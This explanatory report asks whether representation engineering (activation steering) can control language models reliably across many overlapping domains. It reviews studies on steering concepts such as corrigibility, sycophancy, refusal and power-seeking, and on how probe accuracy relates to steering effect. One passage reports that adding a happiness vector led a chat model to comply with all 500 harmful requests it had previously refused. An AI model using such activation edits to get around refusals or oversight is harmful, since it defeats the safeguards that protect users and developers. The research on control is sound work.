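# Does representation engineering support reliable control of language models across many overlapping domains?

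## What representation engineering is and the argument for using it as a means of control

Representation engineering is a family of methods for controlling a language model by changing the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A researcher looks for a pattern in these numbers that goes with some concept, such as honesty or formality, and then strengthens or weakens that pattern while the model writes. This usually changes neither the model's input, as prompting does, nor its weights (the parameters set in training), as fine-tuning does. Many papers call the same practice activation steering or activation engineering.

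Representation engineering has worked in demonstrations with one concept at a time. People who deploy models usually want to control several things, such as medical advice, legal advice, politeness and refusals. In this report, a domain is any subject or kind of behaviour that somebody wants to control, and domains can overlap. For example, a question about whether an employer may read a worker's medical file involves both medicine and law, and the answer should also be polite. The argument that representation engineering can handle many such domains at once has four premises. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

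### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "bank" comes to reflect a "river" a few words back. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities, picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

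The activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token. A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

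where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the sum collects whatever the attention module (Attn) and the small network (MLP) of each layer have added so far.

Because the activation $h$ is already a sum of vectors, anyone with access to the model's internals can steer the model by adding one more, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The steering vector $v$ is a direction associated with some concept, and the steering strength $\alpha$ is the number that multiplies it. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The later layers process the altered activation as they would any other.

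*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) explains the step with an imaginary model whose activations are single numbers. At the sixth layer, the "I" in "I love dogs" has an activation of 20, and the word "wedding" in the same position has an activation of 36. Adding them gives 56, which all later layers then build on. In a real model, the same addition happens for each of the 1,600 or more coordinates. No single coordinate of the residual stream has to represent anything by itself, so the method mostly works with directions rather than individual numbers.

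### The recipe, followed through with weddings

Weddings are also the running example in real experiments by Turner and colleagues, who wanted GPT-2-XL to mention weddings whatever the prompt was about.

The work begins with texts that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. One pair for weddings contrasted the word "weddings" with a blank space, and another contrasted "I talk about weddings constantly" with its negation. The choice of contrast can determine whether the method works. In the same paper, contrasting "Love" with a blank failed to steer the model away from hate when it continued a hateful prompt, but contrasting "Love" with "Hate" succeeded.

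Later methods use many more pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) runs hundreds of multiple-choice questions through the model twice each, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter. Since the two versions differ by a single token, subtracting their activations cancels the question's topic, length and phrasing. A wedding vector made this way would start from a few hundred questions such as "What shall we talk about at dinner?", each with one answer about weddings and one about something else.

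Next the researcher runs the texts through the model and records activations, commonly those of the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that researchers use the last token because attention has carried information from all the earlier text into it.

The recorded activations then have to yield one direction. The most common choice is the difference of means, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it:

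$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

With a single pair, this is one subtraction, as it was for the wedding vector. One can instead train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts from an activation whether the text is about weddings. The probe's weights also form a vector, which one can add instead of the difference vector, though the vector from an accurate probe may steer the model poorly.

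Theory does not predict which layer and strength will work best, so researchers find them by trial and error. The wedding vector had an effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and weakened at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer of two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and found the strongest effects at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

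A steering vector can be applied only so strongly before the text degrades. In an example from the appendix of Turner and colleagues, the second wedding vector at strength 100 produces output that still mentions a wedding but is no longer English. Panickssery and colleagues also saw text quality fall at larger strengths, so they restricted their range. Strengths can't be compared directly across papers because each group scales them differently. One group multiplies the raw difference between activations by the strength, another first rescales its vectors to a standard size, and a third measures strength in standard deviations. A strength of 15 in one paper may therefore be a gentler push than a strength of 2 in another.

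During generation, Turner and colleagues add the vector at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt. Neither adjusts the addition to what the model's activations already represent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the technique's major limitations. A model already writing about a wedding receives the same $\alpha v$ as one explaining tax returns, so the strength $\alpha$ alone does not determine how strongly the behaviour appears.

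The last step is to score the output. With the vector added at its best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. This increase is the on-target effect, the change steering makes in the property the user wants to change. The many completions all continued one opening, "I went up to my friend and said", so the result shows how reliably the vector works across random samples but provides very little evidence about other prompts.

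Turner and colleagues also measured how well the steered model predicted ordinary sentences from the web, using perplexity, a score that falls as prediction improves. Perplexity fell to 0.875 of its value without steering on sentences from wedding-related documents, and to 0.994 on the rest. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so plain prompting did more damage to unrelated text. Steering's off-target effect, meaning any change in something the user wants left alone, looks tiny here. But they counted a document as wedding-related if it contained any of nine words, including "marriage", so an article on divorce law would probably have qualified. That hardly matters with one domain, but it would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to control weddings and family law separately.

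### Where the approach came from

The idea of moving a network's internal state along a meaningful direction predates the language models that made it popular. Turner and colleagues trace it to image generators, where researchers had found a direction that adds a smile to a face, and to word vectors, where simple arithmetic captures some analogies. By 2022 researchers could steer language models with vectors, but they found each vector by a separate optimisation. Four papers from 2023 made the procedure general enough, and reduced its compute enough, for many others to copy it. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their results are best read as history.

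In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to control one concept, truthfulness. They trained probes on the attention heads of LLaMA-7B (heads are the parallel parts of an attention module), picked the 48 heads whose probes performed best, and shifted those heads' outputs in the direction of the average for true answers. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment." The method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. As the strength of the shift increased, the score first rose and then fell, because the model began declining to answer. The same directions also gave small gains on three other question sets without any retuning. Li and colleagues wrote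 that the method alone was far from ensuring truthful answers.

Turner and colleagues published the wedding paper two months later. Their vectors raised the relevance of GPT-2-XL's output to a range of single-word topics by 5 to 20%, except for "art", and a love-minus-hate vector shifted the sentiment of film reviews. With Llama 3, the share of negative reviews that the model continued in a positive tone rose from 42% to 67%. Turner and colleagues say openly that they found their showcase examples by trying contrast pairs until some worked, and that they printed the most compelling of three completions. This is a fair way to show that steering is possible, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often steering will work for a newly chosen concept.

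The name "representation engineering" comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They borrowed their outlook from a school of neuroscience that studies patterns of activity across populations of neurons instead of tracing connections between single cells. They cover the most concepts of the four, though still fewer than twenty: honesty, utility, morality, power-seeking, probability, risk, six emotions, harmfulness, bias, memorisation, dogs, and the location of the Eiffel Tower. They read some of these concepts without steering them.

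Their best-known result, a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, came from a technique that computes a new vector for every input by running the input under two opposed prompts, which takes more than three times the normal computation. A fixed vector of the kind in the recipe raised the same 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 31.0% to 34.1%. The result that did most to publicize the field therefore depended rather little on adding one stored vector, which is the version that would be easiest to extend to a long list of domains.

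Panickssery and colleagues then tested the method on seven behaviours that matter for AI safety, including refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers), with 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector worked less well. The average probability of the sycophantic answer started at 0.63 and fell both when they added the vector (to 0.60) and when they subtracted it (to 0.56).

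To check whether steering harmed the model's general performance, Panickssery and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cut down to two answers each. The unsteered model put a probability of 0.63 on the right answer, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. But guessing between two answers scores 0.50, so the worst steered version lost nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

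After that the literature grew fast. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from a single year. They listed managing multiple concepts, reliability and preserving the model's other abilities as open problems. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe steering as potentially brittle, because a direction that works for one task or kind of text may not work for another.

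Representation engineering is attractive as a means of control partly because it needs very little data and no retraining. Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 example texts, and Li and colleagues could manage with about 40. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. A user can switch a vector on or off for each request and can also adjust its strength by degrees, which a prompt does not allow. The vectors are also interpretable in the sense that each is named after a concept, and one can test the name by adding the vector and examining the output. For someone managing forty domains, forty small, labelled, removable vectors sound much better than forty rounds of fine-tuning.

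### The argument for control across many domains

The recipe relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, the space of all the vectors it could hold at a given layer. If this is right, there is a direction for weddings, activations extend further along it the more the text concerns weddings, and it stays the same whether the text is a novel or a hotel brochure. Turner and colleagues explicitly assume this consistency when they suppose that a love–hate direction remains roughly constant across a broad class of inputs.

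Barez and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form every concept has such a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

where $a_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the text at hand. In the weak form only some concepts work this way. They judge that the evidence supports the weak form, cite substantial evidence that some representations are not linear, and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

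The strong form shows why steering looks as if it ought to scale. If an activation really were such a sum, then adding $\alpha v_1$ would raise $a_1$ by $\alpha$ and leave every other amount where it was. Controlling several domains would only take a longer addition, $h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots$, with one adjustable number for each domain. Written out with its assumptions, the argument runs like this:

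1. Concepts are directions. For each domain on the list, the model has a direction that stands for it and that stays much the same from one input to the next.
2. A direction that detects a concept also controls it. If a vector separates wedding texts from other texts, adding it makes the model write about weddings.
3. Many such directions stay apart. The wedding vector leaves family law, religion and catering alone, and they leave weddings alone.
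4. Pushes along them scale and add. Doubling the strength roughly doubles the effect, and a wedding vector plus a politeness vector produces polite talk about weddings.

Conclusion: a set of steering vectors, one for each domain, can control many domains reliably.

This argument is a reconstruction from assumptions scattered across the founding papers, and some of its premises are better supported than others. The first premise holds for some concepts, as the weak form of the hypothesis allows. But people choose domains because a customer, a regulator or a safety team cares about them, and those concepts may not have clean directions. The argument therefore needs something close to the strong form, at least for the domains the user wants to control.

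Definitions of the linear representation hypothesis often include the second premise in the first. Barez and colleagues, for example, require both that the direction measure a concept and that adding it influence behaviour. A direction can do one without the other. Zou and colleagues warned from the beginning that a good method for reading a representation may fail to control it.

Premises three and four concern control across many domains, and the early demonstrations barely test them. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not exactly at right angles to one another (superposition), so some overlap between vectors is likely. Turner and colleagues were surprised that adding activations from separate runs works at all, given that nothing in training prepares a model for it.

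An experiment that steers with one vector at a time can support the first two premises and the part of the fourth about scaling, but it cannot show that twenty vectors would work together without interfering with one another. Zou and colleagues did steer two tendencies at once, immorality and power-seeking, in a set of text-based games, using a small trained add-on to the model's weights. Both scores rose or fell together, as intended. Because the two tendencies are closely related and the experiment pushed them in the same direction, the result leaves open whether one could increase immorality while holding power-seeking constant.

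### What "reliable" has to mean

The argument would be true but useless if "reliably" in its conclusion meant only that the average output on a test set moves in the right direction. Much of the work from 2023 already meets that standard.

Anyone who depends on a vector to control a model needs it to produce the intended change on nearly every input. Averages can hide the inputs on which the vector did nothing or pushed the model the wrong way. A 90% success rate is excellent for making a model chat about weddings, but at that rate a vector meant to keep a model from recommending drug doses would fail on one request in ten.

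Someone using representation engineering for control also needs an intervention to change little besides the intended property. The degree to which it does so is called intervention precision, and is measured by comparing on-target with off-target effects. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to a chat model that had refused all 500 harmful requests, it complied with every one. Whether a spillover counts as harm depends on what the user wanted. They also found that a vector built from examples of racial bias reduced bias about gender and occupation. They presented this as a welcome sign that the model has a unified representation of bias, but it would be a fault for someone who wanted to control each kind of bias separately.

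Both conditions must then keep holding as domains are added, and even small error rates compound. Suppose that each of twenty vectors works correctly on 95% of inputs, whether that means having an effect or having none, and that their failures are independent. All twenty then work correctly together on about 36% of inputs ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Real failures would tend to cluster, which would raise this figure, and interference between the vectors would lower it.

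The amount of testing also grows with the number of domains. Each vector might disturb every other domain, so $n$ domains require $n(n-1)$ checks. That is 42 for the seven behaviours of Panickssery and colleagues, 380 for twenty domains and 9,900 for a hundred, not counting combinations of three or more.

None of these conditions includes classification accuracy, which is how well a direction separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure and often gives the most favorable results, but it is relevant to reliable control only if the second premise is true.

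## Detecting a concept and changing it are different tasks

The second premise is that if a direction separates wedding texts from other texts, adding it to a model's activations will make the model write about weddings. This sounds reasonable because moving any activation along that direction makes it more like the activation of a wedding text, and the later layers should respond accordingly. Li and colleagues relied on this idea in 2023 when they steered the attention heads whose probes were most accurate.

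An activation has thousands of coordinates, so changing it to score higher on a probe for weddings can make it less like activations from wedding texts in other ways. The later layers also may not respond to the part that changed.

### Two measurements of the same direction

To classify texts with a direction $w$, one multiplies each coordinate of $w$ by the matching coordinate of the activation $h$ and adds up the products. The result, $w \cdot h$, is the text's score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it:

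$$\text{AUROC}(w) = P\left(w \cdot h^{+} > w \cdot h^{-}\right)$$

Everything in this formula comes from recorded activations. A researcher could save them to a file, delete the model and still calculate the classification accuracy of any direction.

Intervention precision depends on how the remaining layers process the added vector, so measuring it requires running the model. Let $S$ be the on-target effect of adding a vector at some strength, and $K$ its off-target effect. One can then report precision as the ratio $S/K$, or set a limit on $K$ and compare the values of $S$ that different directions reach within it.

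For $K$, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, average it over a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

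Here $p_0$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token after sentence $x$ without steering, and $p_T$ gives them with steering.

The ratio is easier to calculate but can mislead. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) divides the rise in a target word's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a vector for continents (Europe against Asia) raised the target's probability by 0.198 and scored 3.3. A vector for mammals against birds raised it by only 0.132 but scored 13.8, because it disturbed the unrelated prompts much less. The vector for odd against even numbers raised it by just 0.006 but still scored 3.4, because it had almost no effect on the unrelated prompts. A fixed budget avoids this problem, because a vector that does nothing useful gets a low $S$ however harmless it is.

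Neither version covers everything a user with many domains would care about. Neutral sentences can reveal general disturbance, but a medical vector could have no effect on them and still change a model's legal advice. A user would need a separate $K$ for each neighbouring domain.

### Why the best classifier points somewhere else

Suppose the activations of texts with the concept scatter around one mean, those of texts without it scatter around another, and both scatters have the same shape. The difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, is the vector from one mean to the other. The within-class covariance, $\Sigma$, records how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and which coordinates vary together.

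If we score the texts with $w$, the average scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, and the scores within each class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good classifier makes the first large compared with the second, so it maximizes

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \Delta\mu$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

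Statisticians call this Fisher's linear discriminant. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, no other way of scoring the texts has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, approaches the same direction with enough data. This direction matches $\Delta\mu$ only in special cases, such as when every coordinate varies equally and independently of the others.

An example with two coordinates shows what the difference means for steering. Let the first coordinate represent weddings and the second formality. Wedding texts are on average one unit higher on the first and no different on the second, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, however, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together:

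$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

For normally distributed scores, AUROC is $\Phi\left(w \cdot \Delta\mu / \sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both directions separate the class averages by 1. The variance within each class is 1 along $\Delta\mu$, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. It is 0.36 along $(1, -0.8)$, which gives an AUROC of about 0.88.

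Subtracting formality helps detect wedding texts, even though they are no more formal than the rest. A text can score high on the first coordinate merely because it is formal, and the subtraction removes that source of error. Similarly, if a forehead thermometer reads higher in warm rooms, a nurse can detect fevers better by subtracting some share of the room temperature, even though cooling the room would not give anyone a fever.

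Adding one unit of the classifier's direction, $(1, -0.8)$, raises the wedding coordinate by 1 and lowers formality by 0.8, so the model would write about weddings in a noticeably more casual style. Adding $\Delta\mu$ raises the wedding coordinate without changing formality.

With a general correlation $\rho$ in place of 0.8, the classifier direction is $(1, -\rho)$, and the two measurements move in opposite directions:

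| Correlation $\rho$ | AUROC of $\Delta\mu$ | AUROC of the classifier | Change in formality per unit of weddings, steering with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.99 | −0.95 |

In the last row the classifier is nearly perfect, yet steering with it changes formality almost as much as it changes the wedding concept. The difference of means is a mediocre classifier in every row but steers with perfect precision. So a high value of one measurement doesn't imply a high value of the other.

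The example assumes that the later layers use the two coordinates as separate controls, and that the user wants formality left alone. If the second coordinate had no effect on the later layers, steering with the classifier would do no harm. Real activations have thousands of unlabeled coordinates, so whether the gap matters in practice has to be tested.

### How large the gap is in real models

Sadeghi and Becker measured it with a family of directions that runs from the classifier to the difference of means:

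$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the covariance, and a very large one gives $\Delta\mu$. They express $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate. In the wedding example $\tau$ is 1, so $\lambda = \tau$ gives the direction $(1, -0.4)$ and $\lambda = 10\tau$ gives roughly $(1, -0.07)$.

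The experiments used three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, steering was measured on TruthfulQA by how far it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, Yelp reviews were cut off after 24 words and followed by "Overall, the experience was", and steering was measured by the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. The experiments applied 14 directions at six strengths and compared their effects at the same small amount of off-target change, measured on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Otherwise, a direction could have looked better only because it disturbed the model more.

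In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$. The best directions for steering were much closer to $\Delta\mu$, at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with $\Delta\mu$ when their off-target effects were equally large.

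The geometry explains most of this. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ is only weakly aligned with $\Delta\mu$ (cosine similarity 0.25 to 0.46), while the budget allows it to push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering curves by assuming that only the component of a push along $\Delta\mu$ has any effect. Their predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 or more in every case, but were consistently too low for Gemma.

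They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which makes 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, steering favoured directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ than detection did. In four of those 59, however, the range of directions that the data could not distinguish from the best one for steering overlapped with the same range for detection. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where adding $\Delta\mu$ made the model slightly less truthful, so there was hardly any steering to compare. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent confirmations would be. Still, an unlucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

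The direction that steers best is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 27 to 56%, but the classifier received up to 120 words of each review, while the steered model received only 24 words and the added phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction had no clear advantage at the main layer, but it did at some other layers and when steering rotated activations instead of adding a vector. These results don't provide a standard value of $\lambda$ to use across domains.

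The experiments have limits that matter for control. Improving the margin between a true and a false answer may not change which answer the model gives. The off-target measure covers only the next token after neutral sentences. The budget was a KL divergence of at most 0.0028 nats, so the results concern small changes to the model's output, although the pattern held at budgets from a quarter to four times that size.

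### Readable at layers where steering does nothing

Even the right direction can fail to change a model's behavior when it is added at the wrong layer, and probing does little to predict this. The same is true of the difference of means, which has looked like a safe choice so far.

Billa tested five kinds of prompt with one-word answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," or "Paris is the capital of". A trained probe classified more than 93% of prompts correctly at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, but steering with the difference of means at early layers left the target word's probability unchanged. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Arithmetic was an exception, though the paper's text doesn't mention it. Steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the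 probability by 0.113, close to the 0.130 at the best layer.

The probe's 93% accuracy may also be weak evidence that it found the concept. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer "November", so if the probe had to separate the same groups that defined the steering vector, a classifier that always answered "not November" would be right 98% of the time.

A second probe that Billa trained gives better evidence. This small neural network had to identify the exact answer among about 256,000 possible tokens, and at layer 5 it succeeded on 91% of sequence prompts. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, still had no effect, so the information was present in a form that adding a vector did not use.

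Sadeghi and Becker report a similar pattern with nearly balanced classes. In LLaMA, the AUROC for truthfulness stays between 0.93 and 0.96 from layer 8 to layer 28. The effect of steering with $\Delta\mu$ peaks at 0.455 at layer 10 and falls to 0.011 by layer 28. Each layer had its own off-target budget, so the comparison between layers is approximate. Still, AUROC barely distinguishes a layer where steering works from one where it has almost no effect.

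The logit lens, a technique from 2020, did predict success in Billa's experiments. It converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into next-token probabilities, using the conversion that normally follows the last layer. If the correct answer has the highest probability, the concept is already in a form that the model's output can use. Billa measures the share of prompts at each layer for which the correct answer ranks first.

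The reason this should work is simple. Write $C$ for the conversion into scores for the next token. It is approximately linear, so for a steering vector $d$

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering can then raise the probability of "Paris" only if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. But a probe can use any pattern that separates the texts, including patterns that $C$ turns into scores for irrelevant words.

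Billa built matched prompts for 25 pairs of concepts, such as solid and liquid or day and night, and could evaluate steering for 24. In five models, each pair's best logit-lens score correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. In a separate demonstration, adding a Paris-minus-London vector at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris. Adding it at the middle layer, where the logit-lens score was zero, had no effect.

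Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that score about zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit-lens score above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stays at 0.84 or above in the other three models.

Two concepts had fair logit-lens scores but barely responded to steering. For odd and even numbers, the word "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the words that the vector promoted, so the vector separated odd from even numbers without strongly promoting the word itself. For gender, the vector promoted "she", but the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4, which left less room for steering to raise it. The gender failure is doubtful, though, because the appendix lists a much larger steering effect than the main text does (0.151 against 0.012).

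The restriction to single-token answers is more serious. The vocabulary has a token for "Thursday" but none that stands for politeness or sound medical advice. The relevant layers also differ. Billa's factual concepts became steerable only in about the last third of the model, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered behaviours such as refusal best near the middle, and truthfulness in LLaMA peaked even earlier. For most domains that people want to control, nobody has shown that the logit lens can replace a direct steering test.

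### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that score texts with a concept higher than texts without it, but make the model express the concept less when added and more when subtracted. These directions are worse for control than ones that detect a concept but have no effect when added, because they push the model the opposite way from what the user intends.

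The researchers studied individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring short-term rewards), refusal and truthfulness. For each head, they computed a difference-of-means vector and kept it if its AUROC was at least 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness). They then steered with each vector at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, discarding strengths that spoiled the output. They counted a vector as inverted if the concept weakened fairly steadily as the strength rose. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet every increase in strength made the model less wealth-seeking.

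The researchers selected the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones from each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, giving 45 of each. Inversion occurred in every model and for every concept tested, but the equal numbers are not evidence of how common it is, because the researchers selected these cases deliberately.

A probe at the steered head cannot distinguish a regular vector from an inverted one. Adding $\alpha\mu$ to an activation changes its score along $\mu$ from $\mu \cdot h$ to $\mu \cdot h + \alpha\|\mu\|^2$, so for a positive $\alpha$ the score always rises, whatever the model later writes. Torop and colleagues therefore looked at later heads that also detect the concept. Adding a regular vector tended to raise those heads' scores, while adding an inverted vector tended to lower them, as if the concept had been absent from the text.

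They turned this into a test. For each later head, they fit a line to how its score changes with steering strength, relative to the score's normal spread, and then average the slopes. They call the result the spoof score because steering fakes the concept's presence at the steered head. A negative score suggests an inverted vector. The test needs only questions, with no generated answers to grade. The spoof score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% of them correctly.

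Torop and colleagues used the test to correct Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention. If some of the vectors this method adds are inverted, it pushes the model both toward and away from the concept. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign of every vector with a negative spoof score, then compared the corrected method with the original in 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model. The correction helped in 27 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen, and Torop and colleagues don't explain them.

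The original method failed to steer truthfulness in Gemma in the intended direction. Without steering, the model scored 0.71. The original method left the score at 0.71 when it was meant to increase truthfulness and raised it to 0.75 when it was meant to reduce it. With the corrected signs, the method raised the score to 0.82 and lowered it to 0.65, as intended.

The heads were therefore usable for steering, but this counts against the second premise because the correction depends on observing how steering affects later parts of the model. Torop and colleagues say that the falling scores accompany inversion but don't explain it. A test that gets about one sign in five wrong would leave about four mistakes in a collection of twenty vectors. Most work steers whole layers, which may behave differently from steering single heads.

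### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Weddings and wealth-seeking give a steering vector something definite to promote. People who deploy models also want correct outputs, and it may be possible to detect correctness from a model's activations but not to produce it by adding a vector.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model of only 3 million parameters, trained from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. The player must combine six numbers to reach a target, and may go back after a bad move. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 and then subtracting 75 gives the answer. The puzzle is useful because a program can determine exactly, after every move, whether the target can still be reached.

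Early in the reasoning, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. The researchers then steered with probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, token position, strength and sign, but nothing helped consistently. In their main tests on attention heads, the difference of means gave one of the best results, correcting 5 of 256 answers and spoiling 4 others. A probe vector applied to all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. When the researchers steered more frequently, more answers changed, mostly for the worse.

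A likely reason is that the correct next move differs from puzzle to puzzle, while a fixed vector makes the same change to the model's activations each time. The same vector can't move the model towards 10 × 50 in one puzzle and 7 × 4 in another. A direction in activation space can represent that a branch is a dead end without representing the way out.

The model is very small, and a larger one might have some general tendency to work carefully that a vector could strengthen. Nwadike and colleagues cite work in which steering a behaviour, such as reducing excessive reflection, indirectly improved the accuracy of reasoning models. But Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, had similar trouble with a model of 2.6 billion parameters. A probe that used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758,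 but steering with directions from probes did not improve the answers. Kirin tried only some methods on one family of models, and the probe may have partly detected how hard the question was.

In medicine, one of the domains in the original argument, even an accurate probe for bad advice does not provide a vector that turns it into good advice, although a vector for medical talk might well exist.

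### When detection does predict control

Detection can still help guide steering. According to Torop and colleagues' summary, Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that steering backfires on individual inputs mainly when the vector separates the two classes poorly. Poor separation is therefore a sign that steering may backfire, though good separation doesn't guarantee that it will work.

For refusal, detection and steering go together. Billa measured how well a refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests at each layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Across the eight layers where steering was also tested, the correlation between separation and steering effect was 0.945. Billa also cites Anthropic's work on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found 171 emotion concepts represented as directions, with effects on the model's behaviour.

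Sadeghi and Becker also found that the choice of direction mattered less when they steered models towards answering "I don't know". They counted how many uncertain wrong answers became abstentions. In Qwen, the difference-of-means direction converted 30% of them and the probe direction 28%. In Gemma, both converted 18%. The gap was clear only in LLaMA, where the difference-of-means direction converted 44% and the probe direction 32%.

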